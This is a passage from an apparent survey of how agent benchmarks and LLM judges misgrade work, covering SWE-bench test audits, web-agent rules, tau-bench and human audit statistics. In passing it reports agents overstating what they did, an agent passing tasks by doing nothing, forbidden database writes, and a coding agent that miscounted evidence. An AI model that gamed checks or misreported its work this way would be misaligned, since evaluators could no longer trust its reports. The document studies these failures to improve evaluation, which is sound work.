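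Rodrigues also had Haiku and Sonnet relabel the saved outputs, each using six versions of the prompt. For Haiku agents on the travel task, one of the twelve combinations of judge and prompt gave an increase in assertions of 0.025. Llama agents showed an increase of 0.037 with the same judge and prompt, and the 0.044 in the table also has an interval just above zero. The small increases for Llama may well be real, since it is an old model and weaker agents could be more likely to accept their teammates' claims. But the largest of these estimates is about a fifth of what the original judge found for the same agents.

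Length limits caused two further problems in comparing the protocols. Sonnet wrote out its reasoning before its labels and hit the limit in 977 of 3,888 replies, and the software counted each missing label as "no error". With two of the prompts, so many labels were missing that broadcasting appeared to reduce mentions, presumably because Sonnet needed longer replies to label outputs full of conflicts. In an earlier trial with Opus 5.5 agents, 304 of 720 agent replies under Full-Broadcast stopped at the length limit, compared with 1 of 720 under No-Sync. Unfinished replies have less room for errors, so Rodrigues drew no conclusion from that trial and repeated it with a higher limit.

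In the repeated trial, shown in the last row of the table, no reply was cut short. By the Opus judge's labels, the asserted rate fell from 0.156 to 0.018 under broadcasting, while the mention rate rose from 0.345 to 0.573. A contradiction judge would probably have scored this team much worse with broadcasting, even though broadcasting removed most of the false statements. Such a judge would wrongly count about 19% of facts as hallucinations without synchronization and 55% with broadcasting.

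Mentions still rose under broadcasting when Rodrigues removed the prompts' invitation to report conflicts in another set of Haiku trials. The rise was larger than before, so the invitation alone doesn't explain the effect. These results all come from one test setup, though, and agents elsewhere may quote each other less.

### The claim that can't be checked

Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim for both the preprint and the unpublished revision. Only the revision's runs could be re-scored, because for the preprint's runs the software had saved the judge's summaries but not the agents' outputs. Nobody can now tell how much of the preprint's rise from 0.492 to 0.658 came from quoted errors. Some of it could have been real contamination, though that seems unlikely given the result on such a similar task.

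The revision found that sharing information only when agents diverged was no better than not synchronizing, and this still holds after the re-score. Its finding that selective broadcasting lowered the hallucination rate on the software task does not hold, because the drop of 0.069 measured by the original judge appears in neither the mentions nor the assertions.

Reported errors may still be worth counting, because the attributed rate shows how much wrong information is circulating. A team could fail because its agents spend all their time discussing whether the trip is to Lisbon or Osaka. Rodrigues would record that as a failure to complete the task, and use "hallucination" only for values that an agent asserts.

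### Agreement among judges

Language models also produced the asserted labels. The three new judges agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.763, but their agreement can't show that Rodrigues was right to prefer the asserted score. When Rodrigues used the same labels to count mentions, the result was close to the original judge's. If the June preprint had used a panel of three judges with the original instruction, their labels would probably have agreed in supporting the claim that broadcasting caused hallucinations, making it look stronger.

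Adding judges from other companies helps less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. To measure how much the judges' errors overlapped, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

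n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n_eff is 2.18, so the nine judges were worth about two independent ones. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9% of the time.

The shared mistakes are especially relevant to a contradiction judge because, on the items that every model got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only about a sixth of all items. Kohli tested models from 2025 or earlier on a sample that deliberately included many sentences people disagree about, so newer judges may do better on ordinary agent outputs. Still, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLM judges and a different kind of automatic judge, and the errors persisted with each vendor's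 more capable models. It lists overly literal reading by all the judges as one possible cause.

A judge's consistency is also weak evidence that its verdicts are correct. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 judges, found that models that reliably repeated their own verdicts often had a severe bias toward the answer in a particular position.

A more useful test is to change the meaning of a sentence slightly and see whether the verdict changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to seven judges of scientific claims. Human annotators had confirmed which edits made a claim go further beyond its evidence and which didn't. Changes of format, tone or word order shouldn't alter the verdict, and did so only 3% to 8% of the time. But removing a hedge, so that "may improve" became "improves", altered it only 21% of the time.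 The judges were better at noticing when a claim became broader, for example from "some" to "all".

Rodrigues's new labels depend on a similar distinction, between "the booking agent says Osaka" and "Osaka". Judges probably do better than 21% here, because removing an attribution is a bigger change than removing a hedge and the new prompt tells them to look for attributions. This would be easy to test by deleting the attributions from some saved outputs and checking whether the labels change from attributed to asserted.

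A better instruction may not be enough by itself. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, compared an LLM judge with human reviewers on 225 runs in which teams of agents handled industrial maintenance tasks. The judge's prompt stated that an agent which correctly reports a limitation is not hallucinating. Reviewers nevertheless found cases where an agent had merely reported that a tool had failed and the judge called it a factual hallucination. Overall the judge flagged 79.1% of runs and people flagged 68.3%, with a kappa of 0.456. Of the 71 runs that people cleared, the judge flagged 36, though Badave and colleagues don't say how many of those involved a reported error. (The reviewers may also have been less independent than the word "blind" suggests, since the judge's verdict was in the file they received and they were told to ignore it at first.)

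Rodrigues planned a human check of 120 outputs, but the labels were still pending in the version of November 13, 2026. Rodrigues calls the lack of this check the study's main limitation. Until those labels are available, the figure of 49 out of 50 rests on language models' interpretations of what the agents meant.

The wording of the annotators' question will matter as much as having people answer it. Annotators asked whether an output contains anything that conflicts with the facts may well flag the planner's sentence about Osaka too, and agree with the original judge. The question needs to be which destination the planner is planning for.

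## Tests and rules that reject correct work in coding and web tasks

A test suite can make a context error by requiring something that nobody told the agent about. It doesn't interpret text, so it can't confuse quoting an error with believing it.

### How hidden tests grade a code change

The tasks in SWE-bench come from problems that developers reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later fixed. The developer who fixed a problem usually added tests along with the new code. The agent gets the original report and the project's code from before the fix, but not the fix or the tests. The grading software then applies the agent's changes, called a patch, to a copy of the old code and runs the tests. The patch must pass every test that failed before the original fix and passed after it, without breaking any that already passed.

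Before adding a task, the benchmark's creators checked that the original fix passes the tests and the old code fails them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, point out that this proves a correct fix can pass, but not that every correct fix would. The developer wrote the tests to check one fix, and the tests may depend on details of that fix that the bug report doesn't mention.

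OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks whether they have missed something. An agent that only made the setting work would fail, because to pass it must make the function display a warning that the setting is out of date, in the exact words the developers agreed on in a later discussion.

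OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to remove those whose tests reject correct work. Three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

### The tasks that o3 often failed

Even this careful review missed a lot. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second audit. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

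The auditors selected the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

| Flaw | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
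| Wide tests, which check behavior missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |

One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to produce diagrams that show the types of variables. Its test is narrow because the test file imports `get_annotation`, a new function from the original fix. If the agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run. Someone who saw only the error message might think the agent had forgotten part of the job.

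One coding task comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. A developer fixed three separate problems with one function in a single set of changes. The task describes only one of those problems, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed.

### What the 59.4% is a share of

Some coverage gave the 59.4% as a share of all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. But the 138 audited tasks are only 27.6% of the benchmark, so the confirmed flaws affect

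0.594 × 0.276 ≈ 0.164,

or about 16% of it. That is 82 tasks out of 500.

If the auditors were right about those 82, at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, and the share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. Applying the 59.4% to them would be a mistake, because the auditors deliberately chose tasks that a model often failed. The 16% minimum is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated for the whole benchmark, though the auditors and Epoch AI may have used different standards for a flawed task.

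The best score of 80.9% left about 95 tasks unsolved. Although 82 tasks were flawed, they may account for fewer of these failures than that, because agents can pass some flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, probably because it had seen some of the fixes in training.

### Adding the missing sentence

Zhang and colleagues count a requirement as hidden only if the agent could not learn it from either the task description or the existing code. This definition addresses the objection to these audits that good programmers are expected to work out some unstated requirements. For example, if every similar function in a project follows the same naming pattern, an agent that ignores the pattern deserves some of the blame.

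An audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents, used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for tests that seemed to enforce requirements that the task descriptions didn't state. When either model flagged a possible hidden requirement, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the description but differed in that detail, then ran the tests on them. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), the tests rejected an alternative that the models judged reasonable.

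The models may have labeled too many alternatives reasonable. Two researchers checked 45 of the suspected requirements without seeing the final verdicts, and both judged 33 of them to be hidden. Some of the 55% is therefore probably wrong, but the problem is clearly common.

The repairs are the best evidence that hidden requirements cause failures. The team added the missing requirement to some task descriptions, left the tests unchanged, and had a small model try again. On average, the model solved the repaired tasks 2.1 more times in eight attempts and showed no change on unrepaired tasks. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven. An added requirement could give away part of the solution, so two models checked the new text for leaks. Most flaws were hard to repair, and only 184 of 588 attempted repairs met the team's standards.

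The flaws were also concentrated in the tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the small model never solved had an unfair test that the team could not repair, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a task is too difficult.

### The successor had similar problems

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. Its tasks are longer, and people had added requirements to the descriptions, which should have prevented many of these errors. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation.

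In the audit that OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes, software screened all 731 public tasks in the benchmark and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 of them broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Both figures leave out any flaws that the first screening missed.

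The engineers also objected more often that the tests checked too little. They saw this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

Datacurve, a data vendor, criticized SWE-bench Pro in May while promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model setups three times on each task, and asked an LLM judge whether the patches were correct. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE.

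The 24% deserves less trust than the engineers' findings. The reference was an LLM judge, which makes errors of its own, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. The sample of 30 tasks is also small, since one bad test can affect all 30 runs of a task. However, drawing tasks at random is better than choosing only those that agents fail.

In October, Scale AI and Reflection AI released a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. That is 66% of the benchmark, but the share of unfair tasks was much lower, because 223 of the repairs changed only the grading files, often to stop irrelevant tests from running. Unstated requirements were the main reason for changing or discarding 141 tasks, or 19% of the benchmark.

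In one of these, the instructions were to use the name of an application's folder if the agent found no other name. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the original fix removed the ".app" ending. The repaired instructions mention removing it.

After the reviewing engineers corrected an instruction, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer solve the task from the new text alone, without seeing the original task or fix. They kept the correction only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This method detects hidden requirements very well because it puts a person in the agent's position, but it is expensive. The engineers also checked the flags that software had raised on 200 tasks and rejected the flags on 45, so automatic benchmark audits need checking as much as any other grader.

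Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the corrected tasks, so there are probably few hidden requirements left. The score may be slightly inflated, because the team used the model's failed runs to help decide which tasks to repair or discard.

### Maintainers and the tests disagree

Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

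The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own strictness. To make that adjustment, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR then divided the approval rates for the models' patches by 68%. The average gap between the tests and the maintainers is 24 percentage points with this adjustment and 35 without it.

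The clear grading errors among these rejections are patches that don't solve the problem or that break something else. Maintainers sometimes object only to untidy code, which the tests were never meant to assess and a human contributor would normally get a chance to improve, so not every rejection is a false pass. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar kind of error and found that at least 26% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if they could run an example in which it broke something that had worked before. Their patches came from a small model, so the rate may be lower for the best agents.

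The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They would have accepted a patch on only one of those tasks, which seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 59.4%. The difference is partly because OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers asked whether a particular patch was good enough to accept. A patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong, or it may be correct but too messy to accept. OpenAI also chose its tasks differently, and 27 tasks from three projects are too few to establish how often unfair tests reject work that should have passed.

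### Web agents that gave the right answer in the wrong form

Benchmarks for web agents often grade runs by rules written for each task, such as requiring an exact answer or a particular final page. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared these rules with labels from six web-agent researchers on 1,302 runs from five benchmarks. Most runs had only one human label, but a second person relabeled one agent's runs on the WebArena benchmark and agreed with the first label on 89.3% of them.

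When the rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, which is the rules' precision. However, the rules rejected 44.1% of the runs that the experts considered successful and passed only 55.9%.

One WebArena task asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. The rule accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it marked the run as a failure, even though the question didn't ask for the name alone.

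These errors affected some agents much more than others. The table shows success rates on WebArena:

| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules scored Claude 24 points lower than the experts did, but Qwen only four points lower. They also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. The LLM judge scored every agent too high and also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, which shows that two graders with opposite biases can agree on a wrong ranking.

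Lù and colleagues tested 12 LLM judges, and none reached 70% precision. The judges' verdicts tended to follow the agent's account of what it had done. In one run, the agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but stopped after adding it to the cart. The judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

### Newer judges on longer runs

The models in that study are now old. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested 27 newer and older judges on 1,019 runs in which agents used websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labeled each run, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement.

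The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of runs. Its precision works out at about 86%, compared with about 70% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's figure is almost the same as in the 2025 study. Precision depends on how many runs succeed, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that better models account for much of the improvement.

Leniency is still the main problem, with false passes outnumbering false fails three to one across all the judges. On 284 especially difficult runs, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell to 69.7%, no better than marking every run as a failure, since about 70% of them were failures. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the judges' verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5% to 7% of them. The judges evidently relied more on what the agent wrote than on the screenshots.

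The human labelers count a run as a failure, even if the answer is correct, when the agent didn't find or check the answer in the environment. Sun and colleagues included this strict rule in the judges' prompt, so the comparison between judges and people is fair. But the rule would be another hidden requirement for the agent unless someone had told it to look the answer up.

*OSReward* gives less information about scripted graders. It compares the judges with the scripts of three older benchmarks and finds good agreement on phones but much less on desktops. It attributes the lower agreement on desktops mostly to lenient judges, but also considers the scripts imperfect. Measuring how often those scripts reject correct runs would require human labels for the same runs.

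### An agent that passes by doing nothing

A rule can also require too little. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that stopped immediately without doing anything, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks on tau-bench. They report this in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which also presents the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, a list of questions for finding faults in benchmarks.

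Those tasks, like the one with the forbidden cancellation, require an unchanged database but no particular message to the customer. When a task does require some text, the text may be as short as "4", which an agent could include by chance or by printing all the data it can find.

The 38% is more than twice the 18% HAL published for o4-mini with the Generalist scaffold on the same airline tasks, though ungraded runs made HAL's figure too low. Airline scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what an agent that does nothing would get. A score of 40% could mean an agent handled 40% of customers well, or that it did little more than leave the database unchanged.

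SWE-bench largely avoids this problem because each task includes tests that fail on the unmodified code. Dan and colleagues confirmed that, in their corrected version, an empty patch fails every task and the original fix passes every task. It is just as easy to test a customer-service benchmark with an agent that does nothing. Any task that this agent passes needs a further requirement, such as evidence that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it refused. The task or the policy would also have to state that requirement, or the grader could wrongly fail agents that followed their instructions.

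Later benchmark developers have used the checklist on their own work. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, meets 28 of the 33 items that apply to it, the most among six benchmarks its developers assessed. A high total offers only limited reassurance, because a single unmet item could let an idle agent pass a third of the tasks.

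## How to run a human audit, and where people err

Much of the evidence against graders so far comes from human labels, but people misread transcripts too. An audit therefore has to measure its reviewers' errors as well as the grader's. Im's audit of 120 tau2-bench runs is a useful example because Im documented every step, including one that went badly.

### Choosing the runs

With a purely random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on common cases. Only 17 of Im's 2,160 runs passed the state check but failed the judge, so a random sample of 120 would contain about one of them. Im instead sorted the runs into groups, called strata, by customer-service desk, safeguard setup and how the graders disagreed, then drew runs from each group.

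Rare cases are then overrepresented, so each run needs a weight. If a stratum holds 400 runs and the auditor labels 20 of them, each label stands for 20 runs. The estimated agreement between a grader and the human labels is

Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of run i, and mᵢ is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't. Im's weights add up to 2,160.

The sample should include runs on which the graders agree. In 52.6% of the runs, the state check, the judge and the boundary check all gave a pass, and an auditor who read only the disputed runs would miss any mistake that all three had made.

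Even 120 runs don't give very precise results. For agreement with people on the task, the 95% confidence interval is 75% to 88% for the state check and 48% to 69% for the judge. The sample is large enough to show that these two graders differ, but not that the state check differs from the boundary check on this measure.

Reading transcripts is slow, which limits the sample size. Annotators for *Counsel* needed about 20 minutes per tau-bench transcript. At that speed, two people labeling 120 runs each would need 80 hours in total. Badave and colleagues report 8 to 12 minutes per run for their industrial maintenance runs.

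### What the annotators could see

The packet Im prepared for each run left out all the graders' verdicts, the reference answer, the agent's model and the safeguard setup. Hiding the model and setup matters if the audit will compare models or setups, because a reviewer who expects the larger model to do better may give it the benefit of the doubt.

Blinding can't remove what an annotator already knows. One of the two annotators, Im, had designed the experiment and presumably knew what kinds of runs the graders disagreed about. The other was a product manager at the same company who had not helped design it. An annotator from outside the company would have been better still.

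### Two independent labels, one revision

The annotators practiced on one run from outside the sample and then froze the labeling guide, which Claude had helped draft. Its instructions were to check what the policy allowed, then whether the policy's conditions were met, and only then what the agent had done. It also had rules for awkward cases, such as a customer who leaves before the agent can act.

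Both people then labeled all 120 runs on the task, policy and commitment questions, without discussing them. That gave 360 pairs of labels:

| Question | Round | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 1 | 0.842 | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Policy | 1 | 0.650 | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Policy | 2 | 0.742 | 0.306 | 0.595 |
| Commitment | 1 | 0.750 | 0.477 | 0.526 |

Agreement on policy was poor. Im had decided beforehand that in that case the annotators would meet once to clarify the criteria and then label that question again, independently and only once. The limit matters because people who keep meeting until their agreement looks acceptable may only be learning each other's habits.

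At this meeting, they adopted the rule of judging compliance by the final state. The rule raised agreement but also changed what the label measured. A team that wants to know whether its agent asks for confirmation before every write would need a separate label.

### Settling the disagreements

After the second policy round, the annotators still disagreed on 80 of the 360 labels, across 62 runs. They settled these in a meeting by reviewing the evidence again, and wrote down a reason for each decision. They were allowed to leave a label unresolved but never did. Im kept the original labels and published them with the final ones.

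Adjudication decided 22% of the labels, so Im repeated the analysis using only labels on which the two people had agreed independently. The boundary check's lead over the judge on the task question barely changed, from 18.2 to 18.6 points, and the state check's lead grew from 23.4 to 27.9. The main results therefore don't depend on adjudication. The repeat analysis doesn't show that the adjudicated labels are right, since the runs that remain are probably the easier ones.

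During adjudication, the annotators also added a rule that if a customer had fully confirmed a request and then ended the conversation, the agent still had to carry it out, and failing to do so was a wrong decision. The rule applied to seven runs. It seems reasonable, but they wrote it after seeing the cases, and someone else might excuse an agent whose customer had left. Because Im published the reasons, a skeptical reader can find those seven runs and recount them without the rule.

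### Why kappa fell when agreement rose

In the second policy round, the annotators agreed on 89 runs instead of 78, yet kappa went down slightly. Working back from Im's figures gives this table for the second round:

| | Annotator B: compliant | Annotator B: violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: compliant | 76 | 7 | 83 |
| Annotator A: violation | 24 | 13 | 37 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 120 |

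For this table, the chance agreement in kappa's formula is

p_e = (83 × 100 + 37 × 20) / 120² = 0.628.

In the first round p_e was only about 0.488, because the labels were more evenly divided. The two kappas are then

round 1: (0.650 − 0.488) / (1 − 0.488) ≈ 0.32

round 2: (0.742 − 0.628) / (1 − 0.628) ≈ 0.31.

Raw agreement rose by 9 points but chance agreement rose by 14, so kappa fell.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two people's "compliant" rates. In the second round π is 0.7625, so chance agreement is 0.362 and

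AC1 = (0.742 − 0.362) / (1 − 0.362) ≈ 0.595.

AC1's estimate of chance agreement is at most 0.5, when the labels are evenly split, and it shrinks as they become lopsided. AC1 therefore avoids kappa's tendency to give annotators a low score because one label is common. Before the study, Im committed to reporting both statistics, which rules out choosing the more flattering one afterwards.

AC1 can overstate agreement, though. Suppose two people read 100 runs and each marks five as violations, with no overlap. Their raw agreement is 0.90 and their AC1 is 0.89. Kappa is about −0.05, which is a much better measure of their agreement when the audit is meant to find violations.

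Calculating agreement separately for each label is more informative. For violations, agreement is twice the number of runs that both annotators marked as violations, divided by the total number of violation labels they gave: 2 × 13 / (37 + 20), or 46%. For compliant runs, it is 83%. The annotators mostly agreed about which runs were compliant but often disagreed about which ones broke the policy.

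The table also shows that A was stricter than B. In 24 of the 31 disputed runs, A saw a violation and B didn't. The final labels contain 83 compliant runs, so 24 of the 31 disputes must have been resolved as violations. Adopting A's label in every dispute would produce the same totals, but the totals don't prove that this happened. No single agreement statistic would show this pattern, so auditors should publish the whole table.

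People can agree much more closely when the question is more factual. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten graduate researchers examine 619 failed runs by agents that operate a desktop computer. For each run, the researchers looked for the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task. Kappa was between 0.77 and 0.88, and raw agreement reached 98.6%. These reviewers could check their judgments against screenshots, tool outputs and the saved state of the machine, while Im's annotators had to interpret a policy.

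### Real defects that one reader missed

Auditors sometimes disagree for reasons other than interpretation. In *Catching One in Five*, two people read 80 of an ordering agent's conversations. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked 9. They agreed on 72 of the 80, which gives a kappa of 0.61. The interval is wide, from 0.33 to 0.83, because there were so few defects.

Both people marked the same eight conversations. Of another eight that only one of them marked, seven contained a real defect that the other had missed. That makes 15 known defective conversations. The person who marked fewer found only eight or nine of them, so an audit by that person alone would have missed at least 40%.

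Both people may also have missed some. Biologists have a similar problem when they count animals that they can't all see, and they use the overlap between two searches to estimate the total:

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each search found and m is the number found by both. Here the estimate is between 15 and 16, which suggests that hardly any defects remain. But the formula assumes that a defect which one person misses is no harder than average for the other to find. A cart error spread over five turns is hard for everybody, so the true number is probably higher.

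A second reader therefore helps to find faults as well as measure agreement. If the budget doesn't cover a second reader for every run, having two people read a random subset would at least show how much one person tends to miss.

### Reviewing only the runs that a judge flagged

*Counsel* saves time by asking people to check the judge's criticisms instead of grading runs from scratch. Three judge setups criticized individual agent steps on tau-bench's retail tasks and a set of data-science tasks. Professional annotators then reviewed the 225 runs in which a judge had flagged at least one error. Of the 1,131 criticisms, they rated 555 correct, 289 correct about the location but badly reasoned, and 287, about a quarter, false alarms.

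Checking only the runs with complaints is a good way to find out how far to trust a complaint, but it can't show how many errors the judges missed. The dataset's paper states this limitation. The results still allow a comparison between judges. On the data-science tasks, one judge made 33 correct criticisms and another made 19, though neither number shows what share of the real errors the judge found.

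Reviewing only the runs that a judge failed would miss nearly all of a lenient judge's mistakes, because those are mostly runs it wrongly passed. A team that reviewed only the 95 runs that Im's main judge failed would not have seen any of the 11 forbidden writes.

### One person checking the judge

Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *ATOD*, tested software that tracks a customer's goals through long synthetic conversations, such as a flight booking on which a dinner reservation depends. They used an LLM judge for some of the scoring. To check their automatic labels, one of them went through 2,880 decisions from 100 conversations and marked whether each was acceptable. The overall agreement was 94.0%:

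| Type of decision | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a goal's status | 1,850 | 94.2% |
| Dependency between goals | 650 | 96.8% |
| Unprompted suggestion: grounded in the conversation | 190 | 95.3% |
| Unprompted suggestion: beneficial to the customer | 190 | 81.6% |

The most subjective question, whether a suggestion helped, contributes so few items that it hardly affects the overall figure of 94%. That figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the judge answers this question.

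The author rejected about 170 of the decisions. Without a second person's labels, we can't know how many of those rejections were mistakes, or how many bad decisions the author accepted. Zhang and colleagues call the audit a preliminary check for this reason. Asking whether a decision is "acceptable" also tends to raise agreement, because the author might have accepted either answer in a borderline case.

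Badave and colleagues also had one human label per run. They describe their kappa in one place as agreement between annotators, but it is the agreement between a person and the judge, so it doesn't measure human error either.

### An audit that confirmed 96% of verdicts

In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result in favor of automatic grading. They built Brain Researcher, a system that helps agents analyze brain scans, and used language models to grade much of its output. For the audit, they checked a random 20% of the scored results (272 items) by hand and confirmed 261 of them, or 96%.

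All 11 disagreements were about whether a cited source supported a claim, and all were small. In nine, the judge called a source unrelated when the reviewer thought it partially supported the claim. The judge never called a source unrelated when the reviewer thought it fully supported the claim, or the reverse. The errors mostly made the system look slightly worse than it was, so they don't undermine the conclusion that it improved the agents' citations.

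A judge can do well on such a question because it is given both the claim and the source. Labeling thousands of such items twice by hand would probably waste people's time, and a random check like this one is a sensible alternative.

The same project shows why people should sometimes check more than the verdicts. One study tested the hypothesis that schizophrenia changes the connections between brain networks more than those within them. A coding agent counted every statistically significant difference as support, even those in the wrong direction, so almost every comparison appeared to support the hypothesis. The automatic review didn't flag the error. A person found it by reading the code and the outputs, and after the correction only 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis.

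### Does seeing the verdict change the label?

Reviewers who see an automatic verdict first may keep their own judgments close to it, an effect called anchoring. The reviewers of Brain Researcher's results checked each item against the recorded verdict. The ATOD author and Counsel's annotators also knew the judge's verdicts, and Badave and colleagues' reviewers had them in their files.

None of these studies measured how much anchoring raised agreement, but the high figures are a reason for some suspicion. In two of the audits, people confirmed 94% to 96% of the automatic verdicts, whereas Im's two annotators, working blind, agreed with each other on only 84% of the task labels. Im's questions were harder, though, which could explain the whole difference.

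Brain Researcher's citation results could be used to test directly for anchoring, where reviewers lean towards the verdict they have been shown. Three judges graded the citations, with only moderate agreement (a three-rater kappa of 0.50). Reviewers could check the same citations after seeing different judges' verdicts. If they confirmed 96% of the verdicts regardless of which judge's they saw, anchoring would be the likely reason.

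High agreement among reviewers doesn't rule out anchoring. Counsel's three annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) on the 15 runs they all labeled. But they had all read the same criticisms before labeling, so a persuasive but wrong criticism could have misled them all.

A judge's notes can still help people find things they missed. The safest procedure is to save both independent labels first, then reveal the automatic verdict and record any change of mind separately.

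The audits can be compared by what their designs are able to measure:

| Audit | Verdict hidden at first | Grader's false fails | Grader's false passes | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Im, 120 runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Counsel*, flagged runs only | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Zhang and colleagues, one author | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues, random 20% | No | Yes | Yes | No |
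| Badave and colleagues, one reviewer per run | No, but told to ignore it | Yes | Yes | No |

"Yes" means only that the design can reveal the error, not that the reviewers found every case.

### When to believe the adjudicated label

An adjudicated label deserves more trust than the grader's if the reviewers had the evidence they needed, reached their verdicts independently and can point to what decides the case. For example, both annotators had rejected the agent's decision on 10 of the 11 forbidden writes in Im's sample before any discussion. The judge passed all 10 and was almost certainly wrong.

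The nine runs that people considered fully correct but the state check failed are less clear. The annotators had no reference answer, so they could have missed a wrong item number that a database comparison would always catch. But the reference answer could also be wrong, or the agent could have found another valid solution. Someone should find the field where the two databases differ and check it against the customer's request and the policy, rather than accepting the human label automatically.

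For a plain fact, such as whether a reservation exists, a working state check is more reliable than a person reading a transcript.

The adjudicated policy labels deserve the least trust. When two people read the same policy and transcript and disagree, the label they settle on may record only which reading prevailed. A judge that applies a different reading hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Im's annotators resolved all 80 of their disputes, which is a little surprising because some of the policy questions may not have had a right answer. In such cases it would be better to label the run as ambiguous and ask whoever wrote the policy what it means.

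## Estimating the true rate from many automatic labels and a few human ones

Weights like the ones Im used to estimate agreement can also give a corrected estimate of the success rate, calculated from many automatic labels and adjusted with a few human ones. There are several ways to calculate it, which agree fairly well on the runs the audit sampled but can differ a lot elsewhere.

### Reweighting the audit

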